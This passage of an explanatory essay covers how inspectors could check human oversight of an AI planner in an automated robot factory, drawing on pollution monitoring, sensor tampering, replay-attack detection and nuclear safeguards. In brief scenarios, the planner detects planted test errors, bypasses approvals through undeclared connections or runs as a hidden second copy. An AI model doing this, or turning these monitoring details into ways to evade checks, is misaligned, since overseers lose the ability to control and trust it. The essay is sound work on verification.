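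Pollution was 1.6 percent higher on unmonitored days. The gap exceeded 7 percent when a county's fine-particle pollution the previous month had been above the level of the annual legal standard, and Zou found no gap when it had been far below. There was also no gap around sites that measured every day, and the gap closed at 490 sites after they stopped measuring. Local governments seem to have contributed to the gap. They were about 10 percent more likely to issue a public warning, which asks people to drive less and save energy, on monitored days.

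The satellite passed over only once a day, at about 10:30 a.m., and measured the whole column of air, not just the air at ground level. Its readings are therefore imprecise, but there is no obvious reason why their errors would follow the EPA's six-day calendar.

An average gap of 1.6 percent is small, and most polluters probably never checked the monitoring schedule. The larger gap in counties close to breaking the law is more worrying for factory inspections, because a plant that fears failing has the most to gain from behaving well on the day it is inspected. A plant would also find this easier than a county does, because resetting a planner's permissions takes less effort than slowing down a sawmill.

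More frequent checks seem to help even if they aren't continuous. At sites that measured one day in three, Zou found a gap of less than 0.3 percent, which could have been chance. The main argument against daily measurement was its cost, which the EPA put in 1993 at about $41,000 per site per year, compared with $21,000 for measuring one day in six. Measurements were expensive partly because people had to collect the filters and take them to a laboratory. A plant's software writes log entries anyway, so continuous reporting would add much less cost.

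In China, local officials used to collect pollution readings and pass them to the central government, which didn't validate them. The officials' promotions depended partly on meeting targets, so they had a reason to report cleaner air than the instruments had measured. From about 2012, monitoring stations began sending their readings to the central government automatically and in real time.

In *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?*, Greenstone, He and colleagues (2022) compared readings from 654 stations in 123 cities just before and just after each city made the switch. Reported levels of PM10 (particles up to 10 micrometres across) immediately jumped by 35 percent of their later average, but satellite readings didn't jump. The cities also kept the same instruments and method for measuring PM10, so officials had probably been under-reporting. Greenstone and colleagues could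 estimate the jump separately for 74 cities, and it was statistically significant in 33.

A plant that sends its regulator a monthly summary is in a similar position to those cities before the switch. Its sensors may be excellent, but someone with an interest in the result decides what to pass on, whereas a live feed sends the readings straight to the regulator.

Automated monitoring does not remove the incentive to cheat, however. *Strategic Capture of Monitors* (Fisman, Wang and Ye, 2026) describes how some Chinese officials sprayed water near the sensors at automated stations. In Xi'an, officials stuffed cotton or gauze into the samplers, and sometimes took it out again when the readings became suspiciously low.

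In 2016 the central government responded by handing the stations to six private firms, which it chose and paid. Cities then began giving those firms other work. The probability that a city had awarded a contract to the firm running its stations rose by 16.6 percentage points, from a base of 12.5 percent. After a city signed such a contract, its reported pollution fell, but satellite readings stayed the same. Fisman and colleagues roughly estimate that collusion undid 65 to 130 percent of the reform's improvement in those cities. A firm that looks after an inspector's sensors should therefore not be allowed to sell the plant anything else, even if the plant doesn't pay it for the monitoring.

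### Sensors that belong to the inspector

Inspectors can avoid some of these problems by installing their own sensors. At the invented plant, they might put a meter on a robot cell's power supply and a counter where finished robots leave the line. A seal on each sensor's case would show whether anybody had opened it. The sensor would digitally sign every reading with a secret key stored inside, so inspectors could tell if someone changed the numbers on the way to them.

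A seal protects only what is inside the case. The officials in Xi'an could change the air that reached the electronics without touching them. Someone at the plant could similarly carry robots around the counter or run a cell from a different power cable. Sensors that measure the same activity in different ways make this harder. A person who wanted to hide 600 robots would then have to produce false but consistent records from the counter, the power meter and a camera at the loading dock.

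The company may object that an inspector's connection could let hackers into the plant. A one-way data link, also called a data diode, removes most of this risk. A typical one sends light down an optical fibre, with only a transmitter at the plant's end and only a receiver at the inspector's. The plant can send readings every second, but nobody at the inspector's end can send a command back. The inspector also can't ask for a lost reading again, so the plant has to number its readings to make gaps visible, and perhaps send each one twice.

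A one-way link ensures that data travel in only one direction, but it doesn't ensure that the data are true. If the plant's own sensors feed the link, someone inside could replace them with a computer that sends last month's readings.

### Checking that readings are live

The Stuxnet malware, discovered in 2010, damaged centrifuges at an Iranian uranium enrichment plant while operators saw normal-looking false readings. In a replay attack, someone records genuine readings and plays them back later. *An Online Approach to Physical Watermark Design* (Liu, Mo and colleagues, 2019) explains why this can be hard to notice. When a process runs steadily, old readings have the same averages and random variation as live ones, so an alarm triggered by unusual values may not go off.

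The control engineers Yilin Mo and Bruno Sinopoli proposed adding a small, secret, random signal, which engineers call a physical watermark, to the commands. Genuine machinery responds to the signal, so live sensor readings contain traces of it. Old readings contain traces of an old signal, so they won't match the current one.

For a simple example, suppose the plant tells a robot arm to move at 500 millimetres per second. The checking device adds a new random amount φ (phi) to every command:

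command sent = normal command + φ

The device knows φ, so it can predict the speed sensor's reading. It then calculates the error:

r = actual reading − predicted reading

If the readings are live, r consists only of the sensor's usual noise, which has a typical size of σ (sigma). The device calculates g, the average of r²/σ² over many readings. For live readings, g should be close to 1, so the device raises an alarm if g is above a chosen threshold.

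Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 2 mm/s and the secret signal 1 mm/s. In a replay, r includes the noise, the old signal still in the recording, and the new signal missing from it. Their variances add to 4 + 1 + 1 = 6, compared with 4 for noise alone, so g should be close to 1.5. With 200 readings and a threshold of 1.17, the device would raise a false alarm in about 5 percent of live tests and catch about 99 percent of replays. At ten readings a second, one test would take 20 seconds.

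The signal makes the arm's movement slightly less smooth, which wastes energy and can reduce quality. Liu and colleagues measure this loss with a standard formula in which it grows with the signal's variance. A signal of 2 mm/s would need about 30 readings instead of 200, but the loss would be four times as large. They therefore have the operator choose the largest acceptable loss, then calculate the signal that is easiest to detect within that limit. The operator can also accept slower detection in return for smoother control, according to the abstract of a talk on the original method in CITRIS's *TRUST Security Seminar*.

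In *DynaMark*, Aftabi, Hanchate and colleagues (2025) adapt the idea to machine-tool controllers, whose behaviour changes too much for a fixed signal to work well. Their software learns to keep the signal weak in normal operation and strengthen it when readings look suspicious. They tried it on an emulated Siemens controller, a simulated mechanical system and a real motor. It detected replays faster than the alternatives they tested and disturbed the machines less. But it needs a model of how each machine normally responds, and engineers have to tune it for each process.

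All of this research assumes that the plant's operator is honest and that an intruder is faking the readings. *Active Detection for Exposing Intelligent Attacks in Control Systems*, by Weerakkody, Ozel and colleagues, shows that watching the data alone can fail to catch an intruder who knows how the system works, which is a good reason to add a secret signal to the commands. An outside inspector has a harder problem, because the company itself may be faking the readings. Its engineers can see every command that reaches the arm, including the secret signal. With a good digital twin, they could calculate how the arm would have responded and send those readings instead.

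An inspector can make sensor data harder to fake by causing a change that never passes through the plant's computers. During an unannounced visit, the inspector could plug a heater into a metered circuit at a random moment, put a known weight on a scale, or hold a freshly drawn card in front of a camera, while a colleague elsewhere watches the feed. These tests show only that the feed was live at that moment, so a sensor under the inspector's own seal is better evidence.

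### What approval records can't show

Even if every record matches, an approval shows only that someone with the right login clicked a button in time. Three measures can give the inspector some idea of whether the supervisor understood the order and could have refused it.

Response times are the easiest to collect, since the log already has the time of each request and decision. They are better for showing that a review didn't happen than that it did. A supervisor who approved 40 large orders in one minute can't have read them, but one who took four minutes over a single order may have been studying it or may have been away from her desk. Comparing the times for complicated and simple requests is more informative. A supervisor who spends eight seconds on everything, from a replacement screw to a new customer, probably isn't reading much. But once supervisors know that someone is measuring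 their response times, they may leave each request open for a while before clicking.

The second measure is the override rate, which is how often supervisors refuse or change what the planner proposes. If 1 percent of the invented plant's roughly 438,000 requests a year are bad, careful supervisors should refuse about 4,400. A year with no refusals would mean that the planner never made a mistake or that nobody was checking, and the second is more plausible. A low rate above zero is much harder to interpret, because a better planner makes fewer bad requests for supervisors to refuse.

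The plant could partly solve this problem by randomly dividing requests between the two supervisors on a shift. Over three months, each would handle about 18,000. If one refused 180 and the other 18, the quality of the planner couldn't explain the difference, because both had received the same mix of requests. One of them must be too strict or too lenient, and an inspector could review a few dozen of their decisions to find out which.

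Refusals are the best evidence in the approval log that a supervisor is able to refuse an order. An inspector can check whether the machines later carried out the refused order anyway. The planner might have resubmitted it under a new number until someone accepted it, or a manager might have reversed the decision an hour later. Pressure to approve orders is harder to find because the log won't show whether a supervisor loses her bonus when production falls behind, or has been told that refusing orders is bad for her career. An inspector would have to read her contract and talk to her in private.

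The third measure is to insert deliberate errors. Airports already test baggage screeners in a similar way, using software that adds images of weapons to X-rays of real bags and records whether the screener notices. At the plant, an inspector could add 50 bad requests to the normal stream over three months. Some might name the wrong customer, and others might order more than the plant has the parts to make. If supervisors refused 40 of them, the estimated catch rate would be 80 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 67 to 89 percent. This is much stronger evidence than a log containing only approvals, because the inspector knows which requests should have been refused.

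Supervisors will approve some of the planted errors, so a separate program has to recognise each one and block it before it reaches a machine. The planner shouldn't have access to the list of planted errors, because it could then learn to label its own requests in a way that reveals which requests were planted.

The result also depends on how realistic the errors are. A company that chose its own test errors could get a perfect score by using obvious ones, such as an order for a million robots. The inspector should base them on mistakes that the planner has really made, including some that nobody caught at the time. They should also be infrequent, because a supervisor who finds a bad request every hour will look harder than one who finds one a month, and so may do better during the test than on an ordinary night. The inspector should report the catch rate separately for each kind of error,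 since a supervisor who reliably catches wrong quantities may still approve an order for a customer who doesn't exist.

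## Finding undeclared activity, with lessons from weapons inspection

An inspector could check every switch, sensor and log entry that the invented plant has declared and still know nothing about an undeclared workshop. Nuclear inspectors face the same problem on a larger scale, because a country could open all its known plants to them and enrich uranium somewhere else. They have worked on it since the early 1990s with legal powers and budgets that no factory auditor has, so their record gives some idea of how far an outsider could test the completeness claim.

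### Correct and complete declarations

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries use nuclear material peacefully, distinguishes between a correct declaration and a complete one. A declaration is correct if everything it lists is as described, and complete if it includes everything the country had to declare. If the invented plant lists 120 robots and an inspector finds all 120, the list is correct, but it is incomplete if a 121st robot is working behind a partition.

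The IAEA used to concentrate on the material that countries had declared. After the Gulf War of 1991, its inspectors learned that Iraq had been running a secret weapons programme, partly at a site they had regularly visited. In 1997 the agency adopted a model agreement, the Additional Protocol, under which countries also report on the buildings at their nuclear sites and on factories that make nuclear equipment. Inspectors can ask to visit other places at 24 hours' notice, or usually two hours if the place is on a site they are already visiting.

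The IAEA's safeguards glossary (2022) sets three goals for countries that have agreed to full inspections, and each has an equivalent at the invented plant.

| What nuclear inspectors try to detect | Equivalent at the invented plant |
|---|---|
| Declared material that has gone missing | Parts that leave the store but never end up in a declared robot |
| Undeclared production at a declared site | Declared machines building extra robots at night |
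| Undeclared material or activity anywhere in the country | A second workshop, or a data connection that is not on the list |

An inspector who carefully tracks parts has a good chance of noticing if any are missing and a fair chance of noticing extra robots. But this tracking does little to help find a second workshop that buys its own parts.

Even the IAEA often can't say whether a country's declaration is complete. In 2024, 137 countries had both a full inspection agreement and an Additional Protocol. The agency concluded that all nuclear material was in peaceful use in 75 of them, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*. For 61 others, it could vouch only for the declared material because it was still evaluating whether they had anything undeclared. The IAEA has written that it can't effectively check whether a declaration is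 complete unless the country cooperates closely.

When the agency reaches the stronger conclusion, it means inspectors looked at everything available to them and found no indication of undeclared material. A factory inspector could honestly write, "We searched these buildings and compared these records, and found no sign of an undeclared machine." The value of that statement depends on how likely the search was to find such a machine if one existed.

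### The plutonium fuel plant at Tokai

The Plutonium Fuel Production Facility at Tokai, Japan, is one of the closest nuclear equivalents of a dark factory. It started up in 1988 to make reactor fuel from plutonium and uranium oxides. Automated equipment handles the material inside glove boxes, which are sealed cabinets that keep workers from breathing in plutonium dust. *Integrated Safeguards for the Plutonium Fuel Production Facility (PFPF)*, a paper by Nagatani, Asano and colleagues on the staff of the plant's operator, reports that automation improved production and reduced radiation exposure, but was expected to make it harder for inspectors to get to the material.

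The inspectors responded by automating their measurements too. Canisters entering or leaving the powder store pass a detector that counts neutrons to estimate the plutonium inside. A sensor records which way the canister is moving, and a camera photographs its number. Because the detector is part of the system that moves the canisters, inspectors get their data during normal production without being there. A later upgrade let the equipment send its readings to the inspectors' office.

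The invented plant could have a similar device at the door of its parts store. Automation may make such measurements easier, since driverless vehicles can be restricted to one route, while people carrying parts by hand may take several.

Seals and cameras save inspectors from repeating their work. If an inspector counts the contents of a store and seals the door, an intact seal on the next visit is good evidence that nothing has left through the door. Cameras in the storage areas at Tokai let inspectors on monthly visits review images instead of measuring the stored plutonium again. The IAEA applied more than 23,000 seals worldwide in 2014 and had more than 2,600 monitoring and measuring systems in operation (IAEA, 2015).

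This equipment did not prevent a long dispute over about 70 kilograms of plutonium. Powder stuck to the machinery at Tokai and collected in cracks and corners. The operator had expected about 1.5 kilograms in each glove box, but three of the 17 boxes together held 43 kilograms, according to Nuclear Monitor's *PU no longer unaccounted for?* (1994). The operator's measurements of the powder from outside the boxes could be wrong by about 15 percent.

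In *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran And Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?* (2005), Edwin Lyman, a critic of the plutonium industry at the Union of Concerned Scientists, explains why that was a problem. By 1994, the plant's books showed about 69 kilograms more plutonium than its stocktakes had found. Fifteen percent of 69 is about 10 kilograms, and the IAEA assumes 8 kilograms could be enough for a bomb. Even if all the plutonium was probably still in the boxes, inspectors couldn't rule out with 95 percent confidence that somebody had taken a bomb's worth.

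The IAEA wanted the operator to cut open the glove boxes and measure the powder directly, but the operator resisted. In May 1994, the Nuclear Control Institute, a campaign group in Washington, made the discrepancy public. The Independent's *Japan's missing plutonium* reported that 70 kilograms would be enough for nine bombs. The IAEA replied that the material was under full safeguards and had never been missing, according to a British minister's answer in Hansard (1994), the record of Parliament. The agency had good reason to think it knew where the plutonium was, but its measurements could not prove that none had ever been missing.

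The operator then agreed to shut down the plant, recover the powder and install new glove boxes and better instruments. The work cost about $100 million. In November 1996 the operator announced that the discrepancy had fallen sharply, to below 10 kilograms, which could still have been more than a bomb's worth. Japanese officials had known about the build-up since 1988.

A company and its inspector could avoid some of this delay by agreeing beforehand how large a discrepancy has to be before the company must open its machines, how soon it must do so, and who pays. Without such an agreement, the company has a reason to keep arguing as long as that costs less than opening them.

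Routine inspections were expensive too. Under the older system that Nagatani and colleagues describe, the Tokai plant stopped for 25 days a year for inspections. At $20,000 an hour, the same stoppage would cost the invented plant $12 million. Tokai's operator proposed replacing most of the scheduled stops with random visits during production, which would recover 22 of the 25 days.

### Design checks at Rokkasho

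Japan's reprocessing plant at Rokkasho is much larger, designed to process 800 tonnes of spent nuclear fuel a year and separate out the plutonium. Once it operates, radiation keeps people out of many of the concrete cells that contain its pipes and tanks, so inspectors had to look inside them during construction.

Inspectors traced critical pipes and used a laser scanner to make a three-dimensional record that could reveal later changes. They had too little time to check every relevant feature, so they checked all of the most important ones and a random sample of the rest. They also revisited some cells at random just before workers closed them for good. They watched the operator calibrate the most important tanks, because inspectors can't tell how much liquid is in a tank without knowing how its depth relates to its volume.

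An inspector at a new robot factory could similarly trace the cables between the AI planner and the machines before builders cover them with floors and panels. This would be easy during construction, but doing it later might mean stopping production. Few existing plants would have had such a check, so an inspector there would have to account for more hidden spaces.

Johnson and Ehinger's *Designing and Operating for Safeguards* (2010) lists more than 50 measurement and monitoring systems and about 70 surveillance cameras at Rokkasho. Planners had recognised that periodic accounting would not be precise enough to detect the loss of a bomb's worth of plutonium in time, so they built their approach around continuous monitoring of the material's movement.

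Cost and lack of space led inspectors to share many instruments with the Japanese authorities, and sometimes with the operator. *Safeguards Lessons Learned from the Rokkasho Reprocessing Plant* describes studies of one way to share them, by splitting an instrument's signal and authenticating the inspectors' copy. Most of the shared systems originally had little or no protection against false data, and adding that protection later was expensive. The IAEA also normally withholds its own readings until the operator has declared its figures. If the invented plant had access to the inspector's count first, it could adjust its own count to match.

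None of this equipment has yet been used through years of full production. No additional plutonium was recovered from spent fuel in 2025, according to the Japanese industry body JAIF.

### Accounting for actuators

Nuclear accounting uses a material balance, which compares what should be in a plant with what is there. At the invented plant, an inspector could apply it to actuators, the motorised joints that move a robot's limbs:

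missing actuators = opening stock + receipts − shipments − scrap − closing stock

Suppose each robot contains 40 actuators. Between two stock counts, the plant receives 100,000 actuators and ships 2,450 robots, which contain 98,000. It scraps another 400, and its stock rises from 5,000 to 6,000. The balance is then:

5,000 + 100,000 − 98,000 − 400 − 6,000 = 600

That is enough for 15 robots. The explanation may be innocent, such as spare parts sent to customers or half-built robots left out of the stock count. Half-built robots would be like the powder in Tokai's glove boxes, but easier to check, because an inspector could count their joints without protective clothing.

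Counting errors could also explain some of the difference. Suppose these errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 100 actuators. To limit false alarms to 5 percent of cases, an inspector should raise the alarm when about 165 or more actuators seem to be missing, because 5 percent of a normal distribution lies more than 1.645 standard deviations above its average.

A real loss of 165 would set off the alarm only half the time, since errors are as likely to hide part of it as to exaggerate it. To detect a loss 95 percent of the time, the real loss has to be another 165 above the threshold:

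1.645 × 100 + 1.645 × 100 = 329

The smallest loss the inspector can detect with 95 percent probability is about 330 actuators, enough for eight robots. The apparent loss of 600 is six standard deviations from zero, so counting errors alone would almost never produce it.

The same rule shows why Rokkasho needed more than accounting. Lyman cites the physicist Marvin Miller's estimate that, with a measurement error of 1 percent and one stocktake a year, the smallest loss accounting could detect there would be 246 kilograms of plutonium, enough for about 30 bombs. More frequent stocktakes help because less material passes through the plant between them.

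Frequent accounting can still miss a large loss for months. At Thorp, a British reprocessing plant, a pipe leaked liquid containing about 190 kilograms of plutonium. The first sign appeared in the plant's accounts, but only about eight months after the leak began. The operator and European officials had described the plant's near-real-time accounting as fully operational.

The robot factory is easier to check than these plants because actuators can be counted individually. Where a plant handles countable items, the IAEA expects the balance to be exactly zero and investigates any difference. If every actuator had a serial number and the plant scanned it reliably, the inspector could look for 600 particular missing actuators instead of testing whether measurement error could explain a gap of 600. An error of 100 is more realistic if staff estimate quantities by weighing boxes or if scanners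 sometimes miss a part.

A company might also take a little at a time. If 100 actuators disappear between each pair of counts, each count has only a 26 percent chance of raising an alarm. Over 12 such periods, the losses add up to 1,200. If the counting errors are independent, the standard deviation of their total grows only to about 346, and one test of the total has a 97 percent chance of detecting the loss. Testing the total doesn't work if a faulty scanner makes the same mistake every time, because the mistakes then add up as fast as the losses.

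The inspector also has to decide how many false alarms are acceptable. If each balance has a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, an honest plant with 12 balances a year has about a 46 percent chance of at least one that year. Reducing the rate to 1 percent would raise the smallest reliably detectable loss from about 330 actuators to 400. Lyman argues that nuclear inspectors should accept more false alarms because the consequences of missing a theft could be so severe. A factory could probably accept them too if an alarm led only to a recount, but not if it stopped production for a week.

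### How a company could hide the missing parts

A company could build 15 secret robots without leaving a gap of 600 actuators in its accounts. The glossary describes several ways to hide missing nuclear material, and most of them would also work for actuators.

| Method | What the company would do | How an inspector could check |
|---|---|---|
| Hide the loss in counting errors | Take 100 actuators at a time | Improve the counts and add up several periods |
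| Falsify the stock record | Report 6,600 actuators in stock when there are 6,000 | Open boxes at random |
| Exaggerate scrap | Report 1,000 scrapped instead of 400 | Count the scrap before it leaves |
| Borrow parts | Bring 600 from a sister plant for the stock count | Count both plants on the same day |
| Use dummies | Fill boxes with worthless copies | Test a sample of actuators |

The IAEA has a formula for how many boxes an inspector should open. If D of N boxes are defective, and the inspector accepts a probability β of missing them all, the number to open is about N(1 − β^(1/D)). If the plant reports 6,600 actuators in 330 boxes of 20, but 30 of the boxes are empty, the inspector would need to open 32 boxes for a 95 percent chance of finding an empty one.

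The company could instead remove two actuators from each of 300 boxes. Nearly every box the inspector opened would then be short, but the inspector would have to count or weigh the contents accurately to notice. Nuclear inspectors likewise combine quick checks for large shortages with slower measurements for small ones.

None of the checks in the table would find actuators that the company bought but never entered in its books. If 600 extra actuators arrived at the factory and later left inside 15 unrecorded robots, the declared accounts would still balance. To find them, the inspector needs evidence from outside those accounts, such as a supplier's records, a counter at the gate or a tip from someone who works there.

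### Inspecting without exposing secrets

A company that is hiding nothing illegal may still have good reasons to keep inspectors away from some of its machines. Arms control agreements have dealt with similar objections by limiting what inspectors see without letting the inspected party refuse inspection entirely.

Under what the IAEA calls managed access, a country may ask for arrangements that protect commercial secrets, but these must not stop inspectors from checking for undeclared activity. The country can also request a separate accounting area around a secret process. Inspectors then measure what goes in and out. At the invented plant, they could count the actuators entering a secret assembly cell and the legs leaving it without learning how the cell puts them together.

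The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has a similar system for challenge inspections, which one country can request if it suspects another of cheating. The country under inspection may cover sensitive equipment, put away papers and log off computers. It can limit chemical analysis to checking whether particular banned or controlled substances are present, so that inspectors don't learn the rest of a company's recipe. It can also ask inspectors to choose a limited number of buildings at random to inspect. If it withholds full access, it must make every reasonable effort to show another way that it is complying.

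A robot factory could cover customers' names and machine settings while leaving the cables, switches and number of machines visible. It might also let a program compare the production schedule with a list of permitted products and give the inspector only a yes or no. But both sides would have to trust the program, and the inspector would need to know that the schedule was genuine.

Choosing rooms at random is a better compromise than a tour that the company plans. If the invented plant has 20 rooms and one contains an undeclared machine, an inspector who chooses five at random has a 25 percent chance of finding it. After four independent visits, the chance is about 68 percent if nobody moves the machine. The company can easily defeat this method if it has enough warning to remove the machine.

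No country requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years, so governments have had little chance to learn how well its managed access would work against a determined cheat.

#### Watching the factory gate

Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union gave up a whole class of ground-launched missiles. The Soviet plant at Votkinsk had assembled one of the banned missiles, the SS-20, and still made a permitted one, the SS-25, whose first stage looked similar from outside. American inspectors therefore monitored the plant's exits, and Soviet inspectors did the same at a missile plant in Magna, Utah.

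The inspectors lived nearby and could check vehicles large enough to carry a banned missile. At Votkinsk they could also X-ray part of a missile inside its container and have a few containers opened each year. They didn't need to watch workers assemble the missiles, so the plant could keep its production methods secret. The treaty allowed this monitoring for 13 years, until 2001.

With a similar gate at the invented plant, inspectors could count finished robots and compare the total with the approved orders. This would provide evidence about unrecorded production without showing them how anything was made. However, a robot is much easier to hide than a missile, because it could leave in an ordinary van or as separate arms and legs in several boxes. Inspectors would therefore have to check far more traffic and watch every exit, including the one for waste.

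A gate count would also reveal little about who was in control. The 2,450 robots that left might match 2,450 orders that the planner had approved by itself. And the plant could send new software to robots it had already sold, changing what they do without anything passing through the gate.

### What is visible from beyond the fence

An outsider who can't enter a factory may still learn something from its electricity use, deliveries and appearance from above. Nuclear inspectors use such evidence. The IAEA, for example, analysed more than 400 satellite images in 2014.

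Electricity use is best at revealing large changes. If the invented plant reported steady production but used a third more power, an inspector would have good reason to ask why. Fifteen extra robots would add only about 0.6 percent to an output of 2,450, and hot weather could easily change the plant's power use by more than that. The grid operator also couldn't see power from a plant's own generators or solar panels.

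Satellite images can show a new building, a larger electricity substation or more lorries at the loading dock, but not whether a person approved last night's schedule. They usually can't show whether a crate contains a household robot or a military one either. Lit windows and a full car park might indicate a night shift at an ordinary plant, but an automated factory can work all night without either.

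Deliveries are more useful because the supplier keeps a separate record of them. Nuclear inspectors compare one site's reported shipments with another's reported receipts. If an actuator maker shipped 100,600 units to the invented plant and the plant recorded 100,000, the inspector would find the missing 600 without entering the factory.

The company could avoid this comparison by buying the other 600 through a middleman or making its own actuators. An inspector could then look further back in the supply chain, at motors, bearings or magnets, but many other industries buy these too. Nuclear exporters have agreed lists of sensitive equipment and materials that they sell only under certain conditions. No comparable system tracks ordinary robot parts, and one might be hard to justify for parts that also go into lifts and washing machines.

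Each kind of outside evidence has innocent explanations, but several together can be persuasive. If a plant used more power, received more actuators and sent out more lorries while reporting the same output, outsiders would have reason to suspect undeclared activity. They could use that pattern to decide where to send an inspector.

### Where the nuclear comparison fails

Material is much easier to account for than authority. If plutonium is missing from a plant's accounts, it must have been measured wrongly, left in a machine, removed, or lost to decay. Permission to give orders can't be tracked this way, because an engineer can give the AI planner access to another production line without taking any access away from the supervisor. An inspector can therefore count every actuator correctly and still not know who gave the robots their orders.

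Factory inspectors also have no obvious amount to look for. The IAEA can plan its work around 8 kilograms of plutonium, its estimate of roughly how much is needed to make a bomb, including processing losses. At the invented plant, one undeclared data connection could let the planner bypass every approval, so cutting the number of undeclared connections from two to one might not reduce the problem at all.

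Software can also change much faster than nuclear material can become a weapon. The IAEA estimates that making bomb parts would take about 7 to 10 days from plutonium metal and 3 to 12 months from low-enriched uranium. Inspectors can use such estimates to decide how often to visit. Someone could change a planner's permissions in seconds and restore them before the next visit, so an inspector would need a continuous record, such as a tamper-evident log.

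Proposals for verifying agreements on AI address part of this problem. In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit suggested that the specialised chips used to train large AI models should occasionally save copies of a model's internal settings, so that inspectors could later check them against the developer's declarations. A factory could similarly save a digital fingerprint of its planning software every minute. This would help to show which version was running, but the software's permissions might change even if the version didn't, so the record would have to include them too. The record also couldn't reveal a second planner on an undeclared computer.

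Nuclear inspectors have rights that factory auditors lack. They can apply seals, take samples and ask for access under agreements that bind governments, and the IAEA's board can report a serious breach to the UN Security Council. A private auditor usually has only a contract with the company. If the company denies access to part of the factory, the auditor can refuse to sign the report but can't force the company to let them in.

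Even with these rights, inspectors would still need cooperation. At Tokai, the operator resisted opening its glove boxes although Japan had agreed to inspections. According to Lyman, the team that planned Rokkasho's safeguards named full cooperation as the most important reason for its success. Lyman argues that the same system would probably fail against a hostile operator. Government inspectors of factories would therefore need the power to enter undeclared rooms, question suppliers and penalize refusal. Without these powers, they could still detect many missing parts, but a company with something serious to hide could decide where they looked.
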